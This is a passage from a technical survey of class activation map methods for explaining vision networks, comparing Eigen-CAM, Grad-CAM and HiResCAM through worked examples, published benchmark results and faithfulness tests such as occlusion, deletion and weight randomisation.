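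Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues show how much a reversed sign can damage heatmaps in a related method, which takes its first direction from the gradients instead of the feature maps. The sign was reversed on 90.7% of their test photographs. The hottest point lay on the object in 31.23% of images without a correction and 90.51% with one. These figures don't measure how often the sign is reversed in Eigen-CAM itself, which depends on the network and the SVD routine.

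A simple safeguard is to compare the heatmap with the plain sum of the feature maps and flip the heatmap's sign if the two are negatively correlated. A monitoring system should use the same centring and sign rule for its reference set and for new images. Otherwise, a software update could flip the sign of the heatmaps and set off alarms.

### Independence of the class

Suppose a second class reads only $A^2$. The gradient of its score is 1 in every cell of $A^2$ and 0 in every cell of $A^1$, so the Grad-CAM weights are 0 and 1. The two heatmaps for this class are

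$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L_{\text{Eigen-CAM}}=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Eigen-CAM map stays the same because its formula does not include a class. All its heat is on cells that have no effect on the second class.

Software can hide the fact that Eigen-CAM does not distinguish between classes. A copy of the library's Eigen-CAM code in Hugging Face's *AURA_CXR* repository accepts a target class but never uses it, so a user who requests a "dog" map and a "cat" map of the same image gets two identical heatmaps without a warning. The library's own description, PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, states the limitation: "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results".

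Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the final classification weights of a brain-scan network with random numbers. The heatmaps from before and after the change had a correlation of 1.000 for Eigen-CAM and 0.330 for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM's heatmaps stayed the same because its formula doesn't use the classification weights. When the random weights extended back to the middle of the network, Eigen-CAM's correlation fell to 0.539, so its heatmaps do depend on what the convolutional layers have learned.

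In many vision transformers, the patch tokens at the last layer cannot influence the prediction. Grad-CAM gives a blank map there, but Eigen-CAM still produces a normal-looking heatmap.

The mathematics doesn't support reading the later components as heatmaps for other classes. The SVD orders the components by strength and makes them perpendicular, without any information about classes. VGG-16's last layer also has at most 196 components, while the network distinguishes 1,000 classes. In the example, the second component does match the second class, but only because that class's score depends on a single feature map that never overlaps with the other one. Muhammad and Yeasin nevertheless show pictures in which the first and second components highlight different objects, and they describe these as support for different categories. *Understanding Your YOLOv8 model with Eigen-CAM*, a tutorial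 by the software company Datature, goes further and presents the components as heatmaps for all the classes a model knows.

The pytorch-grad-cam library also offers EigenGradCAM, which multiplies the feature maps by their gradients before extracting the first principal component. Unlike Eigen-CAM, this makes the heatmap class-specific, but it requires a backward pass and a choice of target.

### How well it locates objects

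Muhammad and Yeasin tested Eigen-CAM by drawing bounding boxes on the ImageNet validation images. They kept the cells above a threshold of 5% to 15% of the map's maximum, depending on the network, and drew a box around the largest remaining region. The table shows the percentage of boxes that were wrong.

| Network | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | Original class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.02 | 71.16 | 67.19 |
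| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 56.51 | 57.20 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 74.26 | 60.09 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 75.29 | 55.37 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 64.84 | 48.34 |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on every network except ResNet-101, but the comparison is uneven. Muhammad and Yeasin scored it on all 50,000 images, while the figures for the other methods cover only correct predictions. Grad-CAM's 56.51% error for VGG-16 also matches the figure Selvaraju and colleagues reported for the ImageNet localisation test, where a box with the wrong label counts as an error. If the scoring was the same here, Grad-CAM's figure includes VGG-16's classification mistakes and Eigen-CAM's does not.

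The ResNet-101 row seems to contain another inconsistency. ResNet-101 already has the structure the original class activation map requires, so Grad-CAM should produce nearly the same map. The gap of more than 16 points between the two methods must come mainly from how the researchers drew or scored the boxes.

Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), in *KPCA-CAM*, repeated the comparison on 5,000 ImageNet images with a single threshold of 15%. They measured the percentage of correct boxes for images that the network classified correctly. Grad-CAM did better than Eigen-CAM, reversing the earlier ranking, with 47.94% against 28.32% on VGG-16 and 69.54% against 55.08% on ResNet-50. Karmani and colleagues observe that Eigen-CAM usually finds the object but highlights only part of it, which makes the box too small.

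Their own method replaces ordinary principal component analysis with a kernel version. It compares positions using a nonlinear similarity function rather than multiplying their responses directly, so it can pick up curved patterns in the data. With a sigmoid function, it drew correct boxes on 72.46% of the VGG-16 images. But it was no better at finding the evidence the network used. Blurring the hottest quarter of each image lowered VGG-16's confidence by about 55 points whether the map came from Eigen-CAM, Grad-CAM or the sigmoid version. The kernel map also has no target class.

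More recent evaluations disagree about Eigen-CAM. Arrighi and colleagues used the pytorch-grad-cam library on conventionally trained classifiers and found that Eigen-CAM performed about as well as Grad-CAM. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, Eigen-CAM's hottest point lay on the object in 83% of images and Grad-CAM's in 84%. A test that removed pixels in order of their heat gave scores of 0.18 and 0.17, respectively, where lower is better. Slight noise added to these photographs changed Eigen-CAM's maps less than Grad-CAM's, but on the tiny images of CIFAR10 it changed them slightly more.

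Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found much larger differences in November 2026. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard object-recognition dataset, the hottest point lay on the object in 55.54% of images for Eigen-CAM and 89.01% for Grad-CAM. On brain scans, it lay in the tumour in 12.22% of images for Eigen-CAM and 19.91% for Grad-CAM. In at least a quarter of the scans, Eigen-CAM put practically no heat on the tumour. Reversed signs could explain some of these failures, because the responses in the networks could be negative and the researchers didn't correct the signs.

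The type of image probably matters too. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, which tends to dominate the feature maps and also determines the class. A tumour covers only a few percent of a brain scan, so the skull and the rest of the brain may dominate the feature maps instead. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) also notes that Eigen-CAM can highlight globally dominant structures instead of those that distinguish the class.

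A single object on a plain background is the easiest case for Eigen-CAM. In a comparison by eye, *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) found that Eigen-CAM located single bacterial colonies more accurately than five other methods, including Grad-CAM. But it also reported that none of the maps clearly showed a causal link between the colony and its class.

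### When the prediction is wrong

Muhammad and Yeasin consider it an advantage that errors in the classification layers don't affect the map. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 0.543 and "collie" 0.133, but the Eigen-CAM map highlighted the collie. In another, the top prediction was "stole", but the map highlighted a Windsor tie, the network's third-ranked prediction. These maps are useful for finding the main object but do little to explain why the network predicted "dogsled".

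Muhammad and Yeasin also tested two images altered with DeepFool, which searches for a tiny change to an image that changes a classifier's prediction. VGG-16's predictions and the Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still covered the objects. They call this robustness and infer that adversarial noise mainly affects the fully connected layers.

The inference goes too far. The fully connected layers receive only the feature maps, and their weights did not change, so the prediction could change only if the feature maps did. The feature maps changed too little, or in the wrong direction, to alter the first principal component.

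This can happen in the two-map example. Suppose the first class leads the second by half a point, and an attacker alters the image so that the two nonzero cells of $A^2$ rise from 1 to 1.5. With the gradients used so far, the first class's score falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so the prediction changes. The sum of squares for $A^2$ rises only from 2 to 4.5, against 40 for $A^1$, and the uncentred Eigen-CAM map stays exactly the same. The Grad-CAM map for the predicted class moves from one pair of cells to the other.

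An alarm that compares Eigen-CAM maps with a reference set would therefore miss this attack. It would also miss any fault confined to the decision layers, such as classification weights that have been damaged or tampered with. It can still react to changes in the dominant pattern, such as those caused by a bright adversarial patch that produces very strong responses. Grad-CAM can also miss attacks, but a change in the decision can affect its map.

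### Object detectors

Eigen-CAM is popular for object detectors such as YOLO, a family of networks that find and label many objects in a single pass. Grad-CAM computes gradients from a single number. *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025) points out that YOLO produces outputs for every cell of a grid, including box coordinates and class scores. To use Grad-CAM, an engineer therefore has to select one output, such as the class score of a particular box, or combine several into one number. In the pytorch-grad-cam library, this means writing a small function that returns that number. With Eigen-CAM, the engineer only has to name a layer and run the image through the network.

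In *A Study on the Reliability of Visual XAI Methods for X-Ray Images*, Stodt, Madan and colleagues (2023) say that gradients are hard to obtain from newer YOLO designs because developers would have to reimplement the connections that skip layers. But training these networks already requires gradients to pass through those connections, and Selvaraju and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on a ResNet, which also has skip connections. The difficulty more likely comes from the software around the model and the choice of target.

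Eigen-CAM produces one map for the whole image, so if the detector reports five boxes and one is false, all five share the same heatmap. Datature's tutorial recommends checking whether the red areas cover the visually important parts of the object, and treats such coverage as a sign that the model is learning correctly. This tests whether the heatmap looks plausible, but a detector could pass while relying on something else to label its boxes.

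Stodt and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM on a YOLOv5x detector that they had fine-tuned on 4,392 chest X-rays to find 14 kinds of abnormality. On 2,966 test images, 72% of its detections were correct (its precision), and its mean average precision, which also accounts for missed findings, was 61%.

Stodt and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a single X-ray. The reference labels contain three boxes for an enlarged aorta, the body's main artery. The detector found one of them, missed the other two and falsely detected an enlarged heart. The Grad-CAM map had strong heat at the correct detection and little at the false one. The Eigen-CAM map did not highlight the right area for the aorta. Stodt and colleagues explain that Eigen-CAM shows the dominant object in the feature maps and has no direct link to the detections.

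One image can't establish which method is more reliable, but the Eigen-CAM failure is expected from its formula. The Grad-CAM result is harder to interpret. Stodt and colleagues take the low heat at the false detection as a correct sign of the error, but they do not state which output they used as the target. If they used the aorta's score, low heat at the heart is normal and is not evidence about the false detection. Investigating that detection would require a separate Grad-CAM map for the score of the false box.

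## Heat on regions the network does not use

A Grad-CAM map can show heat on regions that did not support the class score, even when the engineer has chosen the right target. This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients, a step that Draelos and Carin left out of HiResCAM. How much the error matters depends on the layers between the feature maps and the class score.

### What averaging loses

In the two-map example, the first feature map has the value 6 in the top-left cell, where the gradient is 1, and 2 in the bottom-right cell, where the gradient is −1. The same feature therefore raises the class score in one cell and lowers it in the other, which can happen when the later layers have separate weights for each position. Grad-CAM loses this difference because it applies a single weight of 0.5 to the whole map.

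Averaging the gradients can also give different networks the same Grad-CAM map. Suppose a second network has a gradient of −1 in the top-left cell of the first map and 1 in the other three cells. The average is still 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map is the same. But if the class score is the sum of each response multiplied by its gradient, the first network's score is 2 and the second's is −6. The hottest cell in the second network's Grad-CAM map is the one that lowered its score the most.

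### HiResCAM

HiResCAM multiplies each response by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

For the first network, this gives

$$H^c=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&-1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The calculation needs the same two passes as Grad-CAM. For display, the program again sets negative values to zero, which leaves heat only in the top-left cell.

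The four values add up to 2, the class score. Each value is therefore its cell's contribution to the score, assuming that one fully connected layer with no bias turns the feature maps into the score. The bottom-right cell's response lowered the score from 4 to 2. Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM both put heat on that cell.

Draelos and Carin's proof is a general version of this argument. With one fully connected layer, the score is

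$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

where $b_c$ is the bias and each weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is also the gradient for its cell. The HiResCAM map contains every part of this sum except the bias, which does not depend on the image.

The guarantee holds only if the target layer is the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer follows it. If more layers follow, a large change in a response can switch later ReLU units on or off, so the gradient no longer gives the effect of removing that response. HiResCAM has a weaker guarantee in any network. A cell with no path to the class score has zero gradient and therefore gets no heat.

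Draelos and Carin measured the error on PASCAL VOC photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 altered to meet the conditions of the proof. On the altered ResNet-34, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero because its map is defined as those contributions.

People nevertheless tended to prefer the Grad-CAM maps. When Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps and asked which was more focused on the named object, Grad-CAM got more votes than HiResCAM in 18 of the 20 classes. Its maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% on the altered ResNet-34). Averaging tends to spread heat over more of the object, which makes a map more plausible but can hide a model's reliance on the surroundings.

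The error can also make a sound model look faulty. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on two lung abnormalities that a model had to detect in chest CT scans. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall, while the HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs. An engineer with only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the model was using the wrong organ.

### Where the two methods agree

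In networks with the structure that the original class activation map requires, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, the gradient is the same at every position within each feature map of the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin proved that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps at that layer.

Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM therefore has no benefit at the last layer of a standard ResNet, and averaging the gradients cannot explain any strange heat there. The averaging error can occur in AlexNet and VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers with separate weights for each position, and at earlier layers of a ResNet, where gradients vary from cell to cell.

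### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output, so any heat there must be wrong. They began with a theorem about a small, untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a max-pooling step that keeps the largest response in each block of cells, and one layer of weights. The weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

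When there are more than 20 filters, the theorem gives a lower bound on the expected Grad-CAM value of every cell, including those in the lower half of the image. The bound is proportional to the norm of the image patch beneath the cell, so it is positive unless the patch is completely black. With many filters, the bound grows roughly with the square root of their number.

"Expected" means averaged over random networks. Flipping the sign of every weight in the last layer flips the sign of the weighted sum in every cell, and both versions of the network are equally likely. Any given cell therefore has no heat in at least half of these networks. The theorem shows that the error can arise without unusual weights, but it does not cover trained networks.

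Taimeskhanov and colleagues then studied a trained network, the VGG-style classifier whose grid has its bottom nine rows cut off from the later layers. They kept the connecting weights at zero while training it on ImageNet, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the prediction. The network's first guess was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. One of its first five guesses was correct for 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small drop in accuracy to ImageNet photographs usually having their subject in the centre.

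The researchers prepared two sets of test images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In the first set, each image combined the top 170 rows of one photograph with the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For the second set, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped them so that one animal lay mostly in the bottom band.

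For each heatmap $L$, enlarged to the size of the image, they calculated

$$\mu=100\times\frac{\lVert L_{\text{bottom 54 rows}}\rVert}{\lVert L\rVert},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. The score is 0 if the bottom band has no heat and 100 if it has all of it. A perfectly even map would score 100 × √(54/224), or about 49.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
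|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Even map (calculated) | 49.1 | 49.1 |

Because the measure uses squares, a score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared heat is in the bottom band. Grad-CAM's error was moderate on average, but its scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the first set, so the error was much larger in some images.

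Eigen-CAM, which ignores the classification weights, could not reflect the restriction and scored slightly worse than an even map.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM had nearly the same error as Grad-CAM, although neither uses gradients. All three methods give each feature map a single weight, so the problem is not specific to averaged gradients. HiResCAM scored zero because a cell with no path to the class score has a gradient of zero. Draelos and Carin's stronger guarantee does not apply here, because this network has three fully connected layers.

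These test images are a hard case because the feature maps that support the class respond to both animals, and one weight per map cannot separate the animal that influenced the prediction from the one that did not. A photograph with only grass in the bottom band would probably have less heat there. The experiment shows that the error persists after training, but it doesn't measure how common the error is in ordinary use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that Grad-CAM passes a well-known check in which researchers randomise a network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, so passing that check does not rule out this error.

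### Tests on other networks

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same error in a wider range of classifiers. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and ran each one separately through the convolutional layers and its own classification step, so the other three could not affect its scores. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belonged to the same class, and Grad-CAM put heat on both when it was used to explain the top-left prediction. When the researchers instead multiplied gradients by responses cell by cell at the last layer, as HiResCAM does, almost no heat fell on photographs that could not affect the prediction, and the little that did came from enlarging the map.

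The experiment tested seven networks, including ResNet-152, ResNeXt and GoogLeNet. Its results do not contradict the proof that the two methods agree on such networks, because the experiment altered them so that each classification step averaged only its own quarter of the grid. The gradients were therefore zero in the other three quarters, but Grad-CAM averaged them over all four. Without this alteration, the two methods placed heat about equally well at the last layer.

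Cell-by-cell multiplication works less well at earlier layers, where individual gradients are noisy. Rao and colleagues reduced the noise by blurring the finished maps. This worked well on VGG-19 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts responses between layers. Grad-CAM was also poor at early layers, so neither method gives a reliable fine-grained map there.

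Object detectors have this problem even when they are built on a ResNet. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, computes each box's class score from the part of the feature maps under that box. The gradients are concentrated there, but Grad-CAM averages them and applies the average to the whole image, so it also highlights similar features elsewhere. In *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, Yamauchi (2024) found that only 12.7% of Grad-CAM's heat lay inside the object's true box. The share was 72.6% for an earlier method that scales each cell by the size of its gradient, 74.3% for Yamauchi's refinement of that method, and 73.7% for Zhao and Chan's *ODAM* (2023), another gradient method that makes a separate map for each detected object.

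A map with a low share of its heat inside the box may still be faithful, because a detector may use the surroundings. D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures the effect on the detection, had 11.9% of its heat inside the box. A test that deleted pixels in order of their heat is more informative. The average class probability during deletion, where lower is better, was 0.201 for Grad-CAM, 0.154 for D-RISE and 0.071 for the earlier method that scales by gradient size. The Grad-CAM maps were therefore worse at identifying the pixels that mattered, as well as less focused on the object.

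The evidence is weaker for segmentation networks, which label every pixel. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on U-Nets, using the summed class scores of selected pixels as the target. In a street scene, the Grad-CAM heatmap for "car" also highlighted sky, trees and road, while the HiResCAM heatmap stayed on the cars. The results were similar for a wisdom tooth in a dental X-ray and a tumour in a kidney scan. But the paper compared only example images and favoured heatmaps that matched the object, and the network may use the road to label a car. HiResCAM is also not guaranteed to highlight only the regions a U-Net uses, because a U-Net has many layers after the target layer.

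In a vision transformer that classifies from a class token, patches influence that token by different amounts, so their gradients vary and averaging them can again make the heatmap misleading. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes computing the weights either by averaging the gradients over the patches or by taking the gradient of the class token alone. Both methods give every patch the same weight for a given channel, so using the class token's gradient doesn't remove the problem.

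The choice of layer and position within the layer adds more uncertainty. For one photograph of a terrier and a standard transformer, ViT-B/16, Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible versions of a Grad-CAM map. Some highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. They also reviewed 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. Without details of the adaptation, a reader cannot tell whether heat on the background in a published map comes from the model or from the way the map was made.

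### Cells and pixels

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells in the grid. A heatmap assigns each cell's value to the pixels beneath it, which assumes that the cell represents those pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks preserve local information.

In the restricted VGG-16, a cell can draw on the image up to 90 pixels beyond its own square in every direction, so it can cover a region 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

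The region a cell responds to may not be centred on that cell. *FAME* (2026) found that in the deeper face-recognition networks it examined, cells in the top row of the grid responded to the middle of the face. Heat at the top of such a map could easily be misread as reliance on hair or background.

This also limits what an empty area in a HiResCAM map can show. In the restricted VGG-16, HiResCAM was always blank below pixel row 88, which is 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% of the image had no influence on the prediction. The 82 pixel rows in between could affect the prediction through cells higher up. If the network had relied on something in those rows, the heat would have appeared above row 88.

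### Checking heat on a background

A Grad-CAM map for "wolf" may have heat on the snow. If the model is a standard ResNet and the map comes from its last convolutional layer, the highlighted cells did raise the score. But cells over the snow may also respond to the animal's legs, so the heat's position may not show which part of the image raised the score.

For a VGG-16, a detector or a vision transformer, the engineer should first compute a HiResCAM map for the same target and layer. If the heat on the snow disappears, Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map probably caused it. For example, white fur and snow might activate the same feature map while only the fur affects the score. This check needs the gradients and feature maps, so a monitoring system must either store them in addition to the unscaled Grad-CAM grid or run the image again.

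If the heat remains, covering the snow and rerunning the model would show whether the snow affects the prediction. An Eigen-CAM map with heat on the snow is much weaker evidence of a fault, because it shows only that the feature maps respond strongly there.

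## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

Covering the snow and rerunning the model tests only one region of one image. Before using a method's heatmaps to trigger an alarm, an engineer needs tests that cover many images and produce a score. Several such tests exist, but none measures faithfulness directly, and a method can score well on one test and badly on another.

### Occlusion

In the simplest test, the engineer slides a grey patch over the image, reruns the network at each position and records how far the class score falls. These falls form an occlusion map, which the engineer compares with the heatmap, usually by rank correlation. A rank correlation of 1 means both maps rank the regions in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

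In the two-map example, assume again that one fully connected layer without a bias turns the feature maps into the class score of 2. Setting the top-left cell's responses to zero lowers the score by 6. Zeroing the bottom-right cell raises it by 2, and zeroing either of the other two cells raises it by 1. The Grad-CAM map ranks the bottom-right cell second, although zeroing that cell raises the score most, and the map's rank correlation with the occlusion map is only 0.33. The Eigen-CAM map ranks the cells in the same order, so it has the same correlation. The HiResCAM map, with its negative values kept, has a correlation of 1.

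Selvaraju and colleagues ran the test on 2,510 PASCAL VOC photographs, before Eigen-CAM existed. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for an older method that passes relevance backwards through the network, 0.208 for the original class activation map and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude from Grad-CAM's higher score that it is more faithful than the competing methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so ranking patches by heat was a poor guide to which ones mattered. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261, but later failed a more basic test.

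Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the occlusion map. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that removing a feature has no effect if another one is enough for the same prediction. If a network can recognise a dog from either its face or its tail, hiding the face alone leaves the score unchanged. The occlusion map then shows low importance for the face, even though the network used it.

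### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test hides regions cumulatively, starting with the hottest, and plots the class probability against the share of the image removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the hottest regions first, so a high score is good. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) credits both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues.

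To apply this to the two-map example, we need a probability, so suppose there is one other class whose score is always 0. Softmax then turns the score of 2 into a probability of 0.88. The table shows the probability as the cells are removed in three different orders.

| Cells removed | Grad-CAM order | HiResCAM order | HiResCAM order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
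| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM does slightly worse than HiResCAM because it removes the bottom-right cell, which counts against the class, too early. The two maps score almost the same on the insertion test, with areas of 0.91 and 0.92. Both tests use only how the cells rank by heat, so a Grad-CAM map with 2.9 in the bottom-right cell instead of 1 would get the same scores, although it would look very different.

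Arrighi et al. and Karmani et al. removed or blurred the regions of real photographs that the heatmaps marked as hottest, and Eigen-CAM did about as well as Grad-CAM. These results don't show that Eigen-CAM reflects the model's decision, because most of the photographs have one main object and any map that finds it will pass. A harder test uses pictures with two objects of different classes and runs the deletion test once for each class. Eigen-CAM produces the same map for both classes, so regions are removed in the same order each time.

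The main weakness of these tests is that a half-deleted photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the deleted regions held evidence the network used, or because the network was never trained on images full of grey holes. Scattered holes can do more damage than one compact hole of the same total area, which would favour a map with scattered heat. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) fills the holes from a blurred copy of the image to keep it closer to a natural picture. Deleting regions at random also helps, as a baseline. Grad-CAM clearly beat random order on the breast MRI scans of Poolpol and colleagues, so its ranking of regions was informative.

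Another remedy is remove-and-retrain, a test that *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes. It deletes the hottest pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. Because these classifiers are trained on images with holes, a large loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels carried important information. But as Zhou and colleagues note, a new classifier may reach the same accuracy with a feature that the original network didn't use, and the test would then reject a correct heatmap.

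### Randomising the network

A heatmap can help find faults in a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that heatmaps can easily fail this requirement. They found that some looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained network.

Grad-CAM passed both tests by Adebayo and colleagues. In the main test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each step. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the Grad-CAM maps changed as more layers were randomised, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when no learned weights remained. In the second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until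 the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Grad-CAM's maps for these networks differed from those for a properly trained network and were more disconnected.

On one of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, which makes its pass less clear. Jalwana and colleagues write that Grad-CAM "easily passed", while Tjoa and Guan (2020) cite the same experiment in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* as evidence of a possibly severe problem.

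The formula for SSIM helps to explain the disagreement. It compares matching patches of two maps, $A$ and $B$, and one of its factors measures whether they vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}.$$

Here cov is the covariance between the patches, var is the variance within each patch, and $c$ is a constant. Binder and colleagues observe that two maps of pure noise have no covariance, so this factor is close to zero. A useless, random heatmap therefore gets an excellent result in the randomisation test. Smooth maps, by contrast, can look similar whatever the network has learned. Jalwana and colleagues calculate that interpolation produces 99.9% of the values when a 7 by 7 grid is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Many patches are then nearly flat, so their variances are small compared with $c$ and the factor is close to 1. This probably accounts for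 part of Grad-CAM's high similarity.

Other measures also give conflicting results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a different heatmap method and found that randomising the classification layer reduced the rank correlation more steeply than the linear correlation. Adebayo and colleagues found that for two gradient methods the rank correlation stayed high when they took absolute values of the heatmaps, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

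Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers changes a network less than one might expect. Feature maps with strong responses are still likely to strongly influence the output, because the random weights multiply their large values. In ResNet-34, the shortcut connections carry responses around a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same, so ranking methods by how much their maps change can favour a less faithful method. For example, guided backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test.

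The choice of images can also decide the result. A handwritten digit on an empty background is the only thing a heatmap could reasonably mark, so a trained and a random network may produce similar maps. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one, because it marked the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. They conclude that even when done carefully, the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It is still useful for rejecting a method whose maps never change.

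Part of the Eigen-CAM result follows from its formula. The network can be written as $f(x)=g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ contains the layers up to the target layer and $g$ contains the decision layers after it. Eigen-CAM computes both $O$ and $v_1$ from $\varphi(x)$ alone, so replacing $g$ with random layers leaves its map, $L=Ov_1$, unchanged. The correlation between the old and new maps must therefore be 1, which is the value Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured. Grad-CAM's map can change because its weights depend on the gradients of $g$.

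The test therefore gives new information about Eigen-CAM only when the randomisation reaches the target layer or a layer below it. If the map changes then, it depends on learned features, but the network may not have used those features for its decision. A method can also pass the test and still put heat in the wrong place, as Grad-CAM's maps of the restricted VGG-16 showed.

### Planting a known feature

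The tests so far have no correct answer to compare the heatmap with. An engineer can create one by training a network that has to rely on a particular feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) used models with known feature importance and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features. It is difficult to make sure that the network uses the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network could reach high accuracy using only the animal or only the background, so nobody could know which one a correct heatmap should mark.

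Their solution is to destroy every other clue. They give each image a new label by tossing a coin and then add the feature, such as a watermark, to all images with the positive label. Nothing in the original picture now predicts the label, and a network that ignores the watermark should be right about half the time. One that is right more than 95% of the time must be using it. If $s_i$ is the heat on pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region that the change can affect, the measure is the share of heat in that region:

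$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

It should be close to 1. The region has to be the same for both classes, because a network can also predict "negative" from the absence of a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on photographs of similar bird species, with a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, pixel noise or a watermark as the planted feature. They tested Grad-CAM and four other methods on the 70% of networks that passed 95% accuracy. None of the methods consistently put nearly all its heat in the right region. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features, did best. It put an average of 69% of its heat in the region when the region covered 40% of the image, where heat spread at random would have scored 40%. For most methods, the share did not rise reliably during training,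 although the networks relied increasingly on the planted feature. Grad-CAM's coarse grid alone would make some heat fall outside the edges of a small region, but that doesn't explain the lack of a trend.

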